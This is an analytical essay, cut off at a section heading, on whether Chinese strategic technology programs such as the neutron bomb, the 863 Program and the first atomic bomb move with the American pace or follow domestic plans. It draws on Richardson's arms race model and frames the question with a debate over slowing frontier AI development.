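# Do Chinese strategic technology programs follow the American pace or their own plans?

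## What would show that a Chinese program follows the American pace?

China has run large state programs in nuclear weapons, spaceflight, hypersonic weapons, semiconductors and quantum technology, often while the United States pursued the same goals. Some began after an American threat or achievement, and several aimed at something American engineers had already built. It is less clear whether China also sped up because the United States did, and slowed down because the United States slowed or stopped.

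Artificial intelligence has made this a practical question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called on AI developers, including his own company Anthropic, to slow how fast they make their models more capable, and that autumn some American work did slow. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, objected that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Johnson's objection depends on Chinese labs continuing at their own speed. If they follow the American pace, they would slow too, and the US lead would shrink less than Johnson expects. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down even if Chinese labs don't, because it has about nine times China's computing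 power for AI. But how much of that advantage American labs would have to use to keep up still depends on what the Chinese labs do.

No American slowdown in AI has yet lasted long enough to show how Chinese developers respond over years. The older programs ran for decades, including periods when the American effort surged, stalled or ended. They are the best available record of how Chinese planners respond when the American pace changes, but they are an imperfect guide to AI because ministries and military institutes ran most of them, while companies build most of China's leading AI models.

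### Trigger, benchmark and pace

Talk of China "racing" or "following" the United States often conflates triggers, benchmarks and pace. A *trigger* is a foreign event or threat that leads China to start a program or raise its priority. A *benchmark* is a foreign achievement or date that Chinese planners use to set their own target. *Pace* is how fast the program then moves from one milestone to the next. A program can have both an American trigger and an American benchmark and still move at a pace that the United States doesn't affect.

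China's neutron bomb shows that a program's trigger, the weapon it tries to match and the enemy it is meant for need not all involve the same country. A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation than usual, suited to killing troops on a battlefield. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, pieced together the Chinese program from memoirs, press reports and technical articles. In 1977 Chinese newspapers followed the controversy over an American decision to develop and deploy the weapon in Europe, and General Zhang Aiping, who oversaw defense science, signaled China's interest in the *People's Daily*. The trigger and the weapon to match were both American, but in 1980 Zhang told a visiting American delegation that China needed the bomb as a hedge against the Soviet Union.

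The project's pace had different causes. Some of the weapon designers opposed it because they were already struggling to make existing warheads smaller and lighter. Under orders, they merged the two lines of research to save resources. China ran five related tests between 1982 and 1984, halted all nuclear testing for 30 months from 1985, and successfully tested a finished design on September 29, 1988. By then, the Soviet threat had eased. Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed the weapon, and describes the result as a "technology reserve", meaning a capability that China matched and then set aside.

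Ray weighs five possible drivers of China's neutron bomb program: China's security situation, the weapon's military value, its effect on China's prestige, its cost, and its technical difficulty. Political coalitions shaped how much each driver counted, and no single one explains the program's whole history. Ray does not list the speed of the American neutron bomb program as a driver. It may still have mattered, since Ray did not set out to test it, but the account is coherent without it.

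### Reaction or domestic causes

Scholars of arms competition have argued for a century over whether countries arm in response to their rivals or for reasons of their own. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put the idea of mutual reaction into equations in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces it to a view common at the time, that arms on one side compel arms on the other. Some governments did behave that way. Before 1914, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so how much it built depended on how much those navies grew.

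Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1967, when he said that nuclear build-ups on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). The idea appealed to arms controllers because, if reactions drive the race, restraint should slow it. George Rathjens of MIT wanted to break the cycle by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's arms control director, warned that the Soviets would simply match any weapons bought as bargaining chips.

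Others thought the action-reaction idea was wrong or empty. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called it a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense and a supporter of arms control, agreed that the Soviets built up when the Americans did, but added that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". Brown's quip is no substitute for data, but it describes a possibility that the simple version of the theory leaves out, which is that a rival may respond to increases and ignore restraint. McNamara himself had not always based weapons purchases on the size of the Soviet arsenal. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to double the estimated requirement for strategic forces because the estimates were so uncertain.

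The second account emphasizes domestic causes. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, held that histories of individual weapons had left the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", and attributed the momentum to the self-centered demands of each country's own arms policy. Reaction to a rival is only one of many explanations Nils Petter Gleditsch collected for why states arm. Others include domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule and technological imperatives. On nuclear weapons, Ray draws on three models by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which states build them to counter foreign threats, to have a symbol of modernity, or because a coalition of laboratories, military units and politicians pushes for them. A program that depends on such a coalition can slow down simply because its patron loses office.

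Statistical studies have found little support for the reaction theory. Robin Marra, in a dissertation on American defense budgets, described a growing consensus among researchers that US military spending did not react to Soviet spending. This seemed counterintuitive to Marra, given what American defense planners said they were doing, so Marra looked for flaws in the theory and methods behind it. Marra modeled the budget as four successive decisions, by the military services, the president, Congress and the Defense Department. The gap between what planners say and how budgets move matters for China too, because a leader's speech about the American threat does not show that the threat sets a program's speed. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find little evidence of a stable reaction between rivals. India and Pakistan looked like a better case, with spending that seemed to move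 together from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

The evidence on China is mixed. Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, tested whether China tries harder to innovate when foreign threats outweigh domestic ones, and found some support. But China also raised its research and development spending as a share of its economy when foreign threats were falling and the country was stable at home, so they added a second motive, ambition for power and influence abroad. Their spending measure is a national total, so it cannot show what drove any one program, and a foreign threat is not the same as an American research effort. Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's decades with a vulnerable nuclear arsenal to its leaders' beliefs about deterrence and to political and organizational constraints, which suggests that China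 does not automatically match whatever its rivals build.

A *reaction-driven* program speeds up and slows down with the rival's effort. A *plan-driven* program moves at a speed set by domestic targets, budgets and technical readiness, whatever the rival does. Most real programs will be a mix of the two, so the useful question is how much each influence affects their speed.

### Richardson's equation and a worked example

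Richardson's model gives a way to put that question in numbers. For one country it reads:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here *x* is the country's own level of arms, *y* is its rival's, and *t* is time, so dx/dt is the rate at which the country's arms grow or shrink. The coefficient *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival. The coefficient *a*, which Richardson called fatigue, measures how much the arms a country already has hold back further growth. The constant *g*, which he called grievance, adds the same amount to the growth rate whatever the rival has. A second equation of the same form describes the rival, but it is simpler here to hold *y* at a chosen value and see how *x* changes.

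As Smith points out, Richardson never specified what *x* and *y* stand for, and later researchers have used them for budgets, warships and warheads. For a technology program, they can stand for the effort each side puts in per year, and the constant *g* for everything at home that keeps a program going, such as planned targets, budget lines, prestige and the habits of laboratories. Effort stops changing when dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = (ky + g)/a.

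Now take two programs with the same brake, a = 0.2, facing the same rival effort.

| | Mostly reaction-driven | Mostly plan-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to rival, *k* | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Domestic push, *g* | 2 | 10 |
| Effort when *y* = 100 | (10 + 2)/0.2 = 60 | (2 + 10)/0.2 = 60 |
| Effort when *y* = 50 | (5 + 2)/0.2 = 35 | (1 + 10)/0.2 = 55 |

While the rival's effort, *y*, holds steady at 100, both programs settle at 60, so observing them at that level can't distinguish them. If the rival halves its effort to 50, the first program falls to 35 and the second only to 55. If *y* instead doubles to 200, the first rises to 110 and the second to 70.

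The two programs diverge slowly. If *a* is a yearly rate, each closes about 18 percent of the remaining distance to its new level every year. One year after the rival's cut, the reaction-driven program is still at about 55 and the plan-driven one at 59, a difference that secrecy could easily hide. After five years they are at about 44 and 57. A pause of a few months is therefore a weak test, even if a program does react to its rival.

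The coefficient *a* is also ambiguous. Smith notes that it can represent fatigue, the speed at which a country adjusts toward a level it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation looks the same in each case. A government that wants to follow its rival but adjusts slowly can therefore look like one that is following its own plan.

Smith also describes a broader problem that statisticians call identification, which is that different causes can produce the same data. Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending by Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model, but the growth could also have come from pressures inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third. China has had a third country to worry about for much of its modern history, as the neutron bomb shows. Two programs can also slow together without reacting to each other, because both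 have hit the same technical obstacle.

### Four tests

Steady periods reveal little, so the most useful evidence comes from moments when something changed. Four questions about each program help sort that evidence.

One test is what triggered the program, and the best evidence is what leaders decided and wrote at the time. This test provides the least evidence about pace, but it shows whose behavior worried the leaders, and so whose slowdown might have reassured them.

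The source of a program's deadline can help show whether it follows the American pace. A date chosen to match or beat an American one should move when the American date moves. That reason to move doesn't apply if the date comes from the end of a five-year plan, China's national plan for the economy and society. A past American achievement is an intermediate case, because Chinese engineers can learn from it what to build but have no moving schedule to follow.

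The timing of a program's delays can help show whether it follows the American pace or its own plan. If it is plan-driven, delays should tend to follow failed tests, budget cuts and political upheaval in China. If it is reaction-driven, at least some should follow American delays. The neutron bomb program shows why a single coincidence is weak evidence. Its 30-month halt in testing overlapped with both a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests and a leadership reshuffle that sidelined General Zhang, and the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

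How the program responded when the United States slowed or stopped deserves the most weight, because only then do the two accounts predict clearly different things. The program may ease off or hold its speed. It may also speed up, which would require a negative *k* in Richardson's equation. Something like this happened in 1986. Ray describes how Chinese weapon designers warned their leaders that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree to ban nuclear tests, and proposed testing faster to finish their designs. The leadership approved and funded the plan. The prospect of a ban hurried the Chinese program, presumably because a ban would have put pressure on China to stop testing too. A rival's slowdown that threatened no such deadline might not have this effect.

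### The limits of the evidence

Secrecy is the most basic difficulty. Ray found no reliable estimate of the neutron bomb's cost or of China's nuclear weapons budget in those years. For most military programs, outsiders cannot observe effort, the *x* in the equation, so historians have to infer it from tests, launches and deployments. Those milestones can mislead, because a long gap between tests may mean either that work has stopped or that engineers are busy with a hard problem.

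The Chinese biographies Ray relied on also came late and with a purpose. They appeared from 2000 onward, at least a dozen years after the final neutron bomb test and soon after the Cox Report, a 1999 US House of Representatives report that accused China of stealing American weapon designs. All of them stress self-reliance, and none mentions foreign technology. Histories that stress self-reliance will tend to make a program's pace look homegrown too. American officials seeking money for their own programs, however, have an incentive to present each Chinese advance as a move in a race.

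China has also run only a handful of programs on this scale, and some of them coincided with at most one or two clear American slowdowns. Smith warns that Richardson's model is loose enough for researchers to keep adjusting their measures until the results confirm what they already believed. A historian choosing which episodes to count has the same freedom. Asking the same four questions about every program, including those where the answers don't fit the historian's view, gives some protection against this.

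The sample is also biased toward famous programs. Most of these succeeded, usually after years of persistence. Programs that China slowed or dropped left fewer memoirs and anniversaries, and some may have ended because an American effort ended first. The sample therefore tends to overstate how often China sticks to its plans.

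## How does China set timetables for technology, and how firmly does it keep them?

A deadline is good evidence of a program's pace only if the people running the program try to meet it. Chinese leaders set dates for their technology goals in the five-year plans and in long-range science plans, which run for ten to fifteen years and cover research in more detail.

### From expert proposal to local target

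Five-year plans follow a fairly regular cycle. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) traces how it developed after China gave up its command economy. Preparation can begin two years before publication, according to a summary of their account in China Economic Review's *China's latest five-year plan could be its last*. Planners collect studies and proposals from experts and ministries, and the economist Hu Angang counts four rounds of consultation. In the fall before the plan's first year, the Communist Party's Central Committee usually approves a broad proposal. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning ministry, then drafts the full outline, and the national legislature approves it the following March.

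The outline is only a framework. Ministries and the State Council, China's cabinet, add more detailed plans for single sectors, such as the manufacturing strategy Made in China 2025. Industries and projects in the outline get preferential funding and policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Planners also split some national targets into local ones. The economist Barry Naughton explains in *The Return of Planning in China* (2013) that superiors then judge local officials against those targets, and the results affect the officials' bonuses and promotions.

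China's plans contain two kinds of targets. A *binding* target is one the government commits itself to reaching, and officials answer for it. An *indicative* target is closer to a forecast that the government hopes companies and markets will fulfill. *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization* (Awan, 2026) reports that the plan for those years has 109 major projects and 20 numerical indicators, only eight of which are binding. National spending on research and development, the most important number for technology as a whole, was an indicative target in the two previous plans. *The Post-Target Paradigm* (MacroPolo, 2021) found that almost all the economic and social indicators in the 2021–2025 plan had become soft targets that nobody had a political mandate to meet.

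Naughton points out that even for binding targets, the plans don't specify who is bound or how. The government can keep a promise to build housing by paying for it, but a promise to cut energy use depends on millions of companies. By the same reasoning, a date for a state laboratory to launch a satellite should be firmer than a date for an industry to master a technology.

Some plans are secret. China published its science plan for 2006 to 2020 in full, but it has not published the successor for 2021 to 2035, which the science ministry began drafting in 2019. *China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power* (Cheung, Naughton and Hagt, 2022) attributes this secrecy to a clampdown on information about science and security. Outsiders can't tell whether China is keeping to unpublished dates, and planners can quietly change those dates.

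### The twelve-year plan of 1956

China's first long-range science plan covered 1956 to 1967. *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (Wang, 2015) traces it to a proposal from V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist advising the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Party's Politburo took up Kovda's report in April 1955. By then Chinese leaders had decided to build nuclear weapons, which gave them a stronger reason to organize the country's few scientists. In January 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai announced that the scientific fields China needed most urgently should approach the world's most advanced level by 1967, the end of the third five-year plan.

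About 600 specialists then lived in a Beijing hotel for four to five months, turning proposals from some 1,000 scientists into a single plan. The finished version had 57 tasks, from mining and medicine to rockets. The leadership singled out six as emergency measures: the atomic bomb, missiles, radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers. New institutes for these fields opened within the year. In 1957 about 700 Soviet specialists reviewed the draft, which China then used to negotiate for more Soviet help.

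Mao Zedong expected roughly a decade of peace, and he and other leaders fitted their long-term plans into that window and to the five-year planning calendar. The resulting 1967 deadline didn't match any American date. The United States still mattered as a threat and as a standard. In October 1955 Mao told a group of businessmen that China aimed to catch up with America and surpass it, which he thought would take fifty to seventy-five years.

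The plan then ran into a political purge of intellectuals, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and the withdrawal of Soviet advisers. By 1963 Chinese officials nevertheless believed that 50 of the 57 tasks had reached their goals for 1962, but they recognized that those goals matched the world's state of the art in the 1940s. China had kept to much of its timetable and was still about two decades behind, because the rest of the world had also advanced. Officials replaced the plan with a new one for 1963 to 1972.

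Chinese leaders have not always kept to their plans. After visits abroad in the late 1970s, they approved several hundred large projects with little economic analysis and, in a single year, raised planned imports of foreign equipment more than tenfold. The program collapsed at the end of 1978 (Naughton 2021, *Bringing the Economy to Life*).

### The 863 Program and the American initiative behind it

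The high-technology program that China launched in 1986 is the clearest case of an American action prompting a broad Chinese plan. On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research effort toward a shield against nuclear missiles. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a history of China's space program, reports that the speech led Chinese agencies and institutes to hold a series of meetings on how to respond. Some Chinese scientists saw missile defense as a way for the United States to advance its whole technological base, and they wanted China to answer with its own high-technology program. Others preferred modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. The two sides argued for almost three years, and policy did not change during that time.

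By 1986 Western European governments had set up Eureka, a program of joint research in advanced technology, and Japan had a ten-year policy for promoting science. Liu (2019), in *863计划*, a Chinese magazine history of the program, cites both, along with the American example, as the setting in which four senior scientists decided to act. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted a letter to China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping. The nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the electronics specialist Chen Fangyun and the space engineer Yang Jiachi signed it with him. They argued that money could not buy real high technology, and that if China started late it would struggle to recover. The letter's title proposed that China *track* the world's strategic high technology. Their cover note referred directly to Star Wars and to the reactions it would provoke in every country.

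The four dated the letter March 3, 1986. They bypassed the bureaucracy by having Deng's son-in-law, a former office mate of Wang Daheng, deliver it. Deng replied two days later that the proposal was very important and that a decision must not wait. The program's name, 863, comes from the year and month of the letter.

In the official story, Deng made the decision after the scientists warned him. Gewirtz (2019), in *The Futurists of Beijing*, shows that this leaves out Premier Zhao Ziyang, whom the Party removed from power in 1989 and then largely erased from its histories. Many scholars have quoted a version of Deng's note that omits the sentence putting Zhao in charge. Zhao had been working on the subject since October 1983, when he told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming and cited *The Third Wave*, a bestseller by the American futurist Alvin Toffler. He hoped China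 could skip some stages of industrial development, and he set up research groups to find out how.

Zhao's preparation helps explain why the program moved so fast once Deng had approved the idea. Zhao briefed the head of the State Science and Technology Commission on March 8 and asked for a preliminary plan by August. Some 200 experts joined the discussions in April. When they split over whether to put military or civilian needs first, Deng backed technology that could serve both, with civilian uses as the priority. Zhao sent Deng a list of fifteen projects in September, and by November the Party and government had approved the program with a budget of 10 billion yuan, far more than the 10 million Wang Ganchang had suggested. The total was about half of China's annual defense budget, but it would be spent over many years.

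SDI probably explains the urgency of the scientists' letter better than it explains the content of the 863 program. The program covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Gewirtz reports that nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, neither of which was a direct answer to a missile shield. The three-year delay also makes it hard to see the program as a simple reaction to SDI. Zhan (2024) notes in *美国"星球大战"计划与中国国防战略的转型* that China first responded publicly by criticizing SDI for spreading the arms race into space, and changed course only after the scientists wrote.

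In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the American initiative's aim to stopping limited strikes, and in 1993 the Clinton administration ended it under that name. There is no sign that 863 slowed in response. In April 1991 Deng publicly endorsed the program with an inscription that urged China to develop high technology and build industries from it. In 1992 the leadership approved the crewed space program that 863's space experts had proposed. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes a program that continued through three successive five-year plans.

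The main delay came earlier, while SDI was still running. From 1987 to 1992, the space part of the 863 program waited for approval while officials argued about its cost and engineers argued about the type of spacecraft. In one 1988 vote, a shuttle beat a capsule by 84 points to 83.69, but the group later chose the capsule.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence that 863's pace didn't depend on SDI. The Soviet Union collapsed in the same years, which also changed China's military situation. A reaction to SDI's cutback would most likely appear in research on lasers and space weapons, but Gewirtz gives only each field's share of total funding, not spending by year. There was little reason to expect a reaction in the civilian fields, which made up most of the program. Once China had set up and funded biotechnology institutes, a smaller American missile shield was no reason to close them.

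### The plans for 2020, 2030 and 2035

In 2006 China adopted a fifteen-year science plan that twenty working groups had spent more than two years preparing. According to *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006), it committed the country to becoming an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and a world leader in science and technology by 2050. The planners wanted "indigenous innovation", meaning technology that China developed or at least controlled itself. They also listed sixteen megaprojects, including advanced chips, large passenger aircraft, and crewed spaceflight with lunar exploration.

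Funding for the megaprojects was uneven in the years to 2020. Naughton (2021), in *The Turning Point*, found that the program started small and gained momentum gradually, and that the government then quickly increased funding when the global financial crisis hit at the end of 2008. The crisis began in the United States, but Chinese leaders were trying to support their own economy, and the plan gave them a list of projects ready to fund. A program can therefore speed up for reasons unrelated to its schedule or a rival's research.

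One of the 2006 plan's main goals was to raise research and development spending to 2.5 percent of GDP by 2020. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 kept that goal. China reached 2.4 percent, and Cheung and colleagues found that this was the only science and technology target in the five-year plan that it missed. The shortfall was about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), more than the combined 2020 budgets of the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Even so, the miss was small for a goal set so far in advance.

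In 2016 the government announced another set of megaprojects running to 2030, including aircraft engines, brain science, deep-space exploration and quantum technology. It added artificial intelligence in 2017, the year of its national AI plan. It is too early to judge the final results of these projects. The public goals for 2035 are very broad. Leaders want "major breakthroughs" in core technologies by then, and they want China to be at the global frontier of innovation.

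The legislature approved the 15th five-year plan on March 12, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, especially in fields where China depends on the United States, Europe and Japan, such as semiconductors, software, machine tools and high-end instruments. Other priorities include nuclear fusion, 6G communications, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. The Research Service's long list of the plan's industrial priorities includes only one numerical goal, 85 percent self-sufficiency in seeds. The plan is also vague about growth, which the government aims to keep "within an appropriate range", as CGTN's *Graphics* (2026) reports. It is clear about where Chinese leaders want money and effort to go, but much less specific about when each technology should be ready.

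### Do plans steer events or ratify them?

Scholars disagree about how much these documents matter. Heilmann and Melton argue that planning remains central to almost every area of Chinese policy. In their account, planners avoided the rigidity of the old command economy by adding local experiments and mid-course reviews, which let them change a plan without abandoning it. Their best-known example is the 2006–2010 plan's target of cutting energy use per unit of economic output by 20 percent. China reported a cut of 19 percent.

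Naughton replies that the success was less impressive than it looks. After the plan began, statisticians raised the figure for energy use in 2005, the starting point, by 5 percent. Measured from the old figure, the cut would have been about 15 percent. China had also achieved similar reductions in most earlier five-year periods. More importantly, the energy target was supposed to help move the economy away from heavy industry, and that didn't happen. Officials had concentrated on a number their superiors could check. In earlier testimony, Naughton (2007) had described China's plans as ambitious but marked by conflicting objectives and "an unimpressive past track record".

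The strong results for 2016 to 2020 give Heilmann and Melton some support, but those results are open to a similar objection. The achievements that Cheung and colleagues highlight include patent filings, citations of scientific papers and China's place in an international innovation ranking. These are easy to count and can rise without a matching rise in technical ability.

There is also evidence that plans formalize decisions already made. The decision to build the bomb came before the 1956 plan, and a list of 53 projects from the Academy of Sciences became the basis for the national plan. Cheung and colleagues describe the 2021–2025 plan as a decision to "stay the course", on the assumption that existing policies were right. Harris (2026) finds in *Plenums and Plans in China* that five-year plans have become more regular since 1979 but less prescriptive. Sometimes, though, planning clearly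 changed what happened. The emergency measures of 1956 created new institutes within months, and the 863 program gave scientists a budget a thousand times larger than one of its proposers had suggested.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Naughton's criticism is strongest for targets that depend on the behavior of the whole economy. Planning has more effect where leaders give a particular organization a task and money, and make someone responsible for the result. Still, *China's Turning Point* (Naughton 2021) describes a "180 degree turn" in Chinese industrial policy after 2006, when the government began to commit far more resources to it. A funded project with a named manager is therefore better evidence of a program's pace than a line in a five-year plan.

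Even those projects often miss their dates. In 1977 China notified the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite positions, that it planned to launch a communications satellite to a fixed position above the equator in 1980. Leaders had reason to hurry because other countries were filling the available positions, but the satellite did not reach orbit until April 1984. Deng had first tried to buy one from the United States, but the talks failed. Then the chief designer, Ren Xinmin, insisted on developing a more advanced rocket engine, although China already had the technology for a faster, easier solution. Ren feared that if China dropped the engine, it might not try again for decades. Kulacki and Lewis count this decision to put a future capability ahead of the launch date as a key reason for the delay.

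### Foreign yardsticks in domestic plans

Chinese planners usually set dates by their own calendar but take their benchmarks from abroad. In 1956 the benchmark was the world's most advanced level, and in 1986 it was the foreign technology that scientists in the 863 program were to track. The goals for 2035 include reaching the income per person of a mid-level developed country. A program under such a plan can follow other countries in choosing what to build while keeping its own schedule.

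The effect of a foreign slowdown on China's plans depends on how their goals are defined. It would not change a goal of matching what another country has already achieved, as many of the goals of 1956 were. A goal of reaching a certain rank, however, becomes easier if other countries slow down. China rose from 29th to 14th in the Global Innovation Index during the 2016–2020 plan. If the countries above it had made no progress, it could have reached 14th with less effort, and officials who only wanted that rank could have eased off early.

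China's aims have become more ambitious, which makes easing off less likely. The scientists of 1986 mainly wanted to keep China from falling further behind. The planners of 2006 hoped to leapfrog into leading positions in new industries by 2020, and the 15th five-year plan aims for both independence and global leadership. In 1955 Mao allowed seventy-five years, or fifteen five-year plans, for overtaking the United States, and this plan happens to be the last of them. A government that wants to lead has less reason to slow down when the leader does than one that only wants to keep up, because it can use the slowdown to get ahead.

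## What set the speed of China's first atomic and hydrogen bombs?

Chinese leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, a year before the 1956 science plan listed it as an emergency measure. On January 15, Mao Zedong and other Party leaders heard reports on uranium and atomic physics from Li Siguang, the minister of geology, his deputy Liu Jie, and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Mao said that the leadership had been too busy to deal with nuclear weapons but would have to sooner or later, and that with Soviet help China must succeed. The leaders then approved a weapons program, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives.

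American nuclear threats are the usual explanation for China's decision to build the bomb. The United States threatened China with atomic weapons during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in September 1954, when China shelled an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The China Project's *The story of China’s first atomic bomb* describes the second threat as critical in convincing Mao that China could not be secure without the bomb. The essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* summarizes the view of some historians that the threats explain only when Mao acted, and that he wanted the bomb because of a much older nationalism.

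Even the timing had other causes. Prospectors had recently found promising uranium deposits in two provinces. In October 1954, Mao had also asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor.

### Soviet help and its limits

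Khrushchev agreed to help China with weapons in 1957, for reasons that had more to do with Soviet politics than with the United States. In June he defeated rivals in the Soviet leadership, and Mao quickly backed him. In October the two governments signed an agreement that promised China a model atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment to enrich uranium, and sample missiles. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt. A second agreement, in September 1958, set 1959 or 1960 as the date for completing the projects.

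Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the program range from 640 (Russian sources) to more than 1,000 (a Chinese vice minister's recollection). According to Shen and Xia, the specialists could share more in some fields than in others.

| Field | What China received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A reactor and a cyclotron, finished in 1958, and training for physicists | Secret results outside the agreements |
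| Bomb material | Uranium prospectors, plant designs and some equipment | Key technology for enriching uranium |
| Bomb design | Lectures on a Soviet bomb from 1951 | The model bomb, its blueprints and any newer design |
| Missiles | The R-2, which the Soviet army had already retired | Research materials on the longer-range R-12 |

Soviet workers loaded the model bomb into sealed cars on a railway siding, where guards watched it day and night for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send it. On June 20, 1959, Soviet leaders approved a letter telling China that they were suspending the delivery. They feared that the transfer could wreck negotiations in Geneva on a nuclear test ban if the United States and Britain learned of it. They added that China would need at least two more years to produce bomb material anyway, so the delay would do no harm.

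Shen and Xia think the main reason was distrust. In August 1958 China had again shelled Nationalist-held islands, this time without consulting Moscow. It had also stalled for months before handing over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and the missile arrived with a crucial part missing. Chinese officials later code-named their first atomic bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

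The alliance deteriorated further, and the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left by August 23, 1960. Of the 30 industrial projects Moscow had promised to help build, only nine were complete by September. Another nine shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

### Building through the famine

China still had the beginnings of a nuclear industry. Workers were building a plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium, a complex at Jiuquan to make plutonium, and a weapons base in the highlands of Qinghai. Construction at Jiuquan was lagging, so in April 1960 planners decided to concentrate on enriched uranium. The first bomb therefore depended on Lanzhou, but the Soviet specialists installing the equipment there left that July. According to The China Project, Chinese teams pieced together shredded Soviet documents for clues about how to continue.

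The Chinese leadership had already set new dates. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai announced that China would start from the beginning and spend eight years developing the bomb. The Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, aimed for a breakthrough in three years, command of the technology in five, and a stock of bombs in eight, by 1967.

By the summer of 1961 the famine had made the program's cost hard to defend, and senior officials argued over whether to continue or wait until the economy recovered. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026) describes widespread opposition within the government to a project that drew on the whole country's industry. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed defense research, wanted to press on, and Mao agreed. On July 16 the Party's Central Committee ordered other ministries to transfer people and facilities to the Second Ministry, including 86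 senior scientific and industrial staff, several instrument factories, a team of experienced miners and a sanatorium. It also had all the ministry's supplies travel as military freight so they would arrive on time.

In September 1962 the Second Ministry proposed a two-year plan to test a bomb in 1964, or in the first half of 1965 at the latest. Mao approved it in November. To speed up the work, the leadership set up a special commission under Zhou, with seven vice premiers and seven ministers. Its members controlled most of the resources the project might need, so they could settle disputes between ministries themselves.

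The bomb was nearly ready by September 1964, and the commission debated when to test it. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*, describes one group favoring October and another the following spring. Zhou's letter to Mao, which Shen and Xia reproduce, mentions a third option of waiting, because of "strategic considerations," until China had built new bases and produced missiles and warheads. Mao chose the earliest option because he thought the bomb's purpose was to scare people. Officials then moved the test from early to mid-October to avoid foreign guests visiting for the national day, and chose the exact day according to the weather. China tested the bomb on October 16, within the window the ministry had proposed two years earlier.

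### What the Soviet exit cost

Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal was a serious setback but came too late to stop the program. They argue that without the Soviet agreements there would have been no test in 1964. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China did not depend on Soviet aid at all. It cites a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on track for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. But this doesn't show that the aid was unnecessary, because by 1960 China had already received years of training, the plant designs and much of the equipment. Shen and Xia use the same study to show how many problems Chinese engineers had to solve on their own after the withdrawal.

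Whether China was on schedule also depends on which schedule one uses. It was early by Mao's schedule of June 1958, which allowed ten years to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. It probably also met the target dates set in 1959 and 1962, but officials set those after Moscow began to withhold help, so they already allowed for some of the resulting delay. The dates in the Soviet agreements are a better measure of that delay. China was supposed to finish the projects by 1960 and, according to the June 1959 letter, could produce bomb material by mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, about two and a half years after the mid-1961 date.

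The Soviet withdrawal caused some, but not all, of this delay. The famine began before the specialists left and lasted well after, and the original dates may have been too optimistic. There is no good way to divide the delay among these causes. Still, finishing an enrichment plant without its designers must have added a good deal of time, and the orders of July 1961 show how many people and factories China had to divert to make up for their absence.

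American intelligence analysts first overestimated the speed of China's program and then underestimated it, so their surprise at the 1964 test is poor evidence that China had moved unusually fast. In May 1958 they mainly expected the Soviet Union to station its own nuclear weapons in China, perhaps by 1962. In December 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left, a US National Intelligence Estimate put the most likely date of a first Chinese test at 1963, with a range from 1962 to 1964. By that forecast, China was about a year late. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a test site nearly ready at Lop Nur in Xinjiang, but analysts still judged that a test would probably not come before the end of the year. They thought China lacked enough bomb material, which they expected to be plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb seven weeks later.

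### The 1968 target

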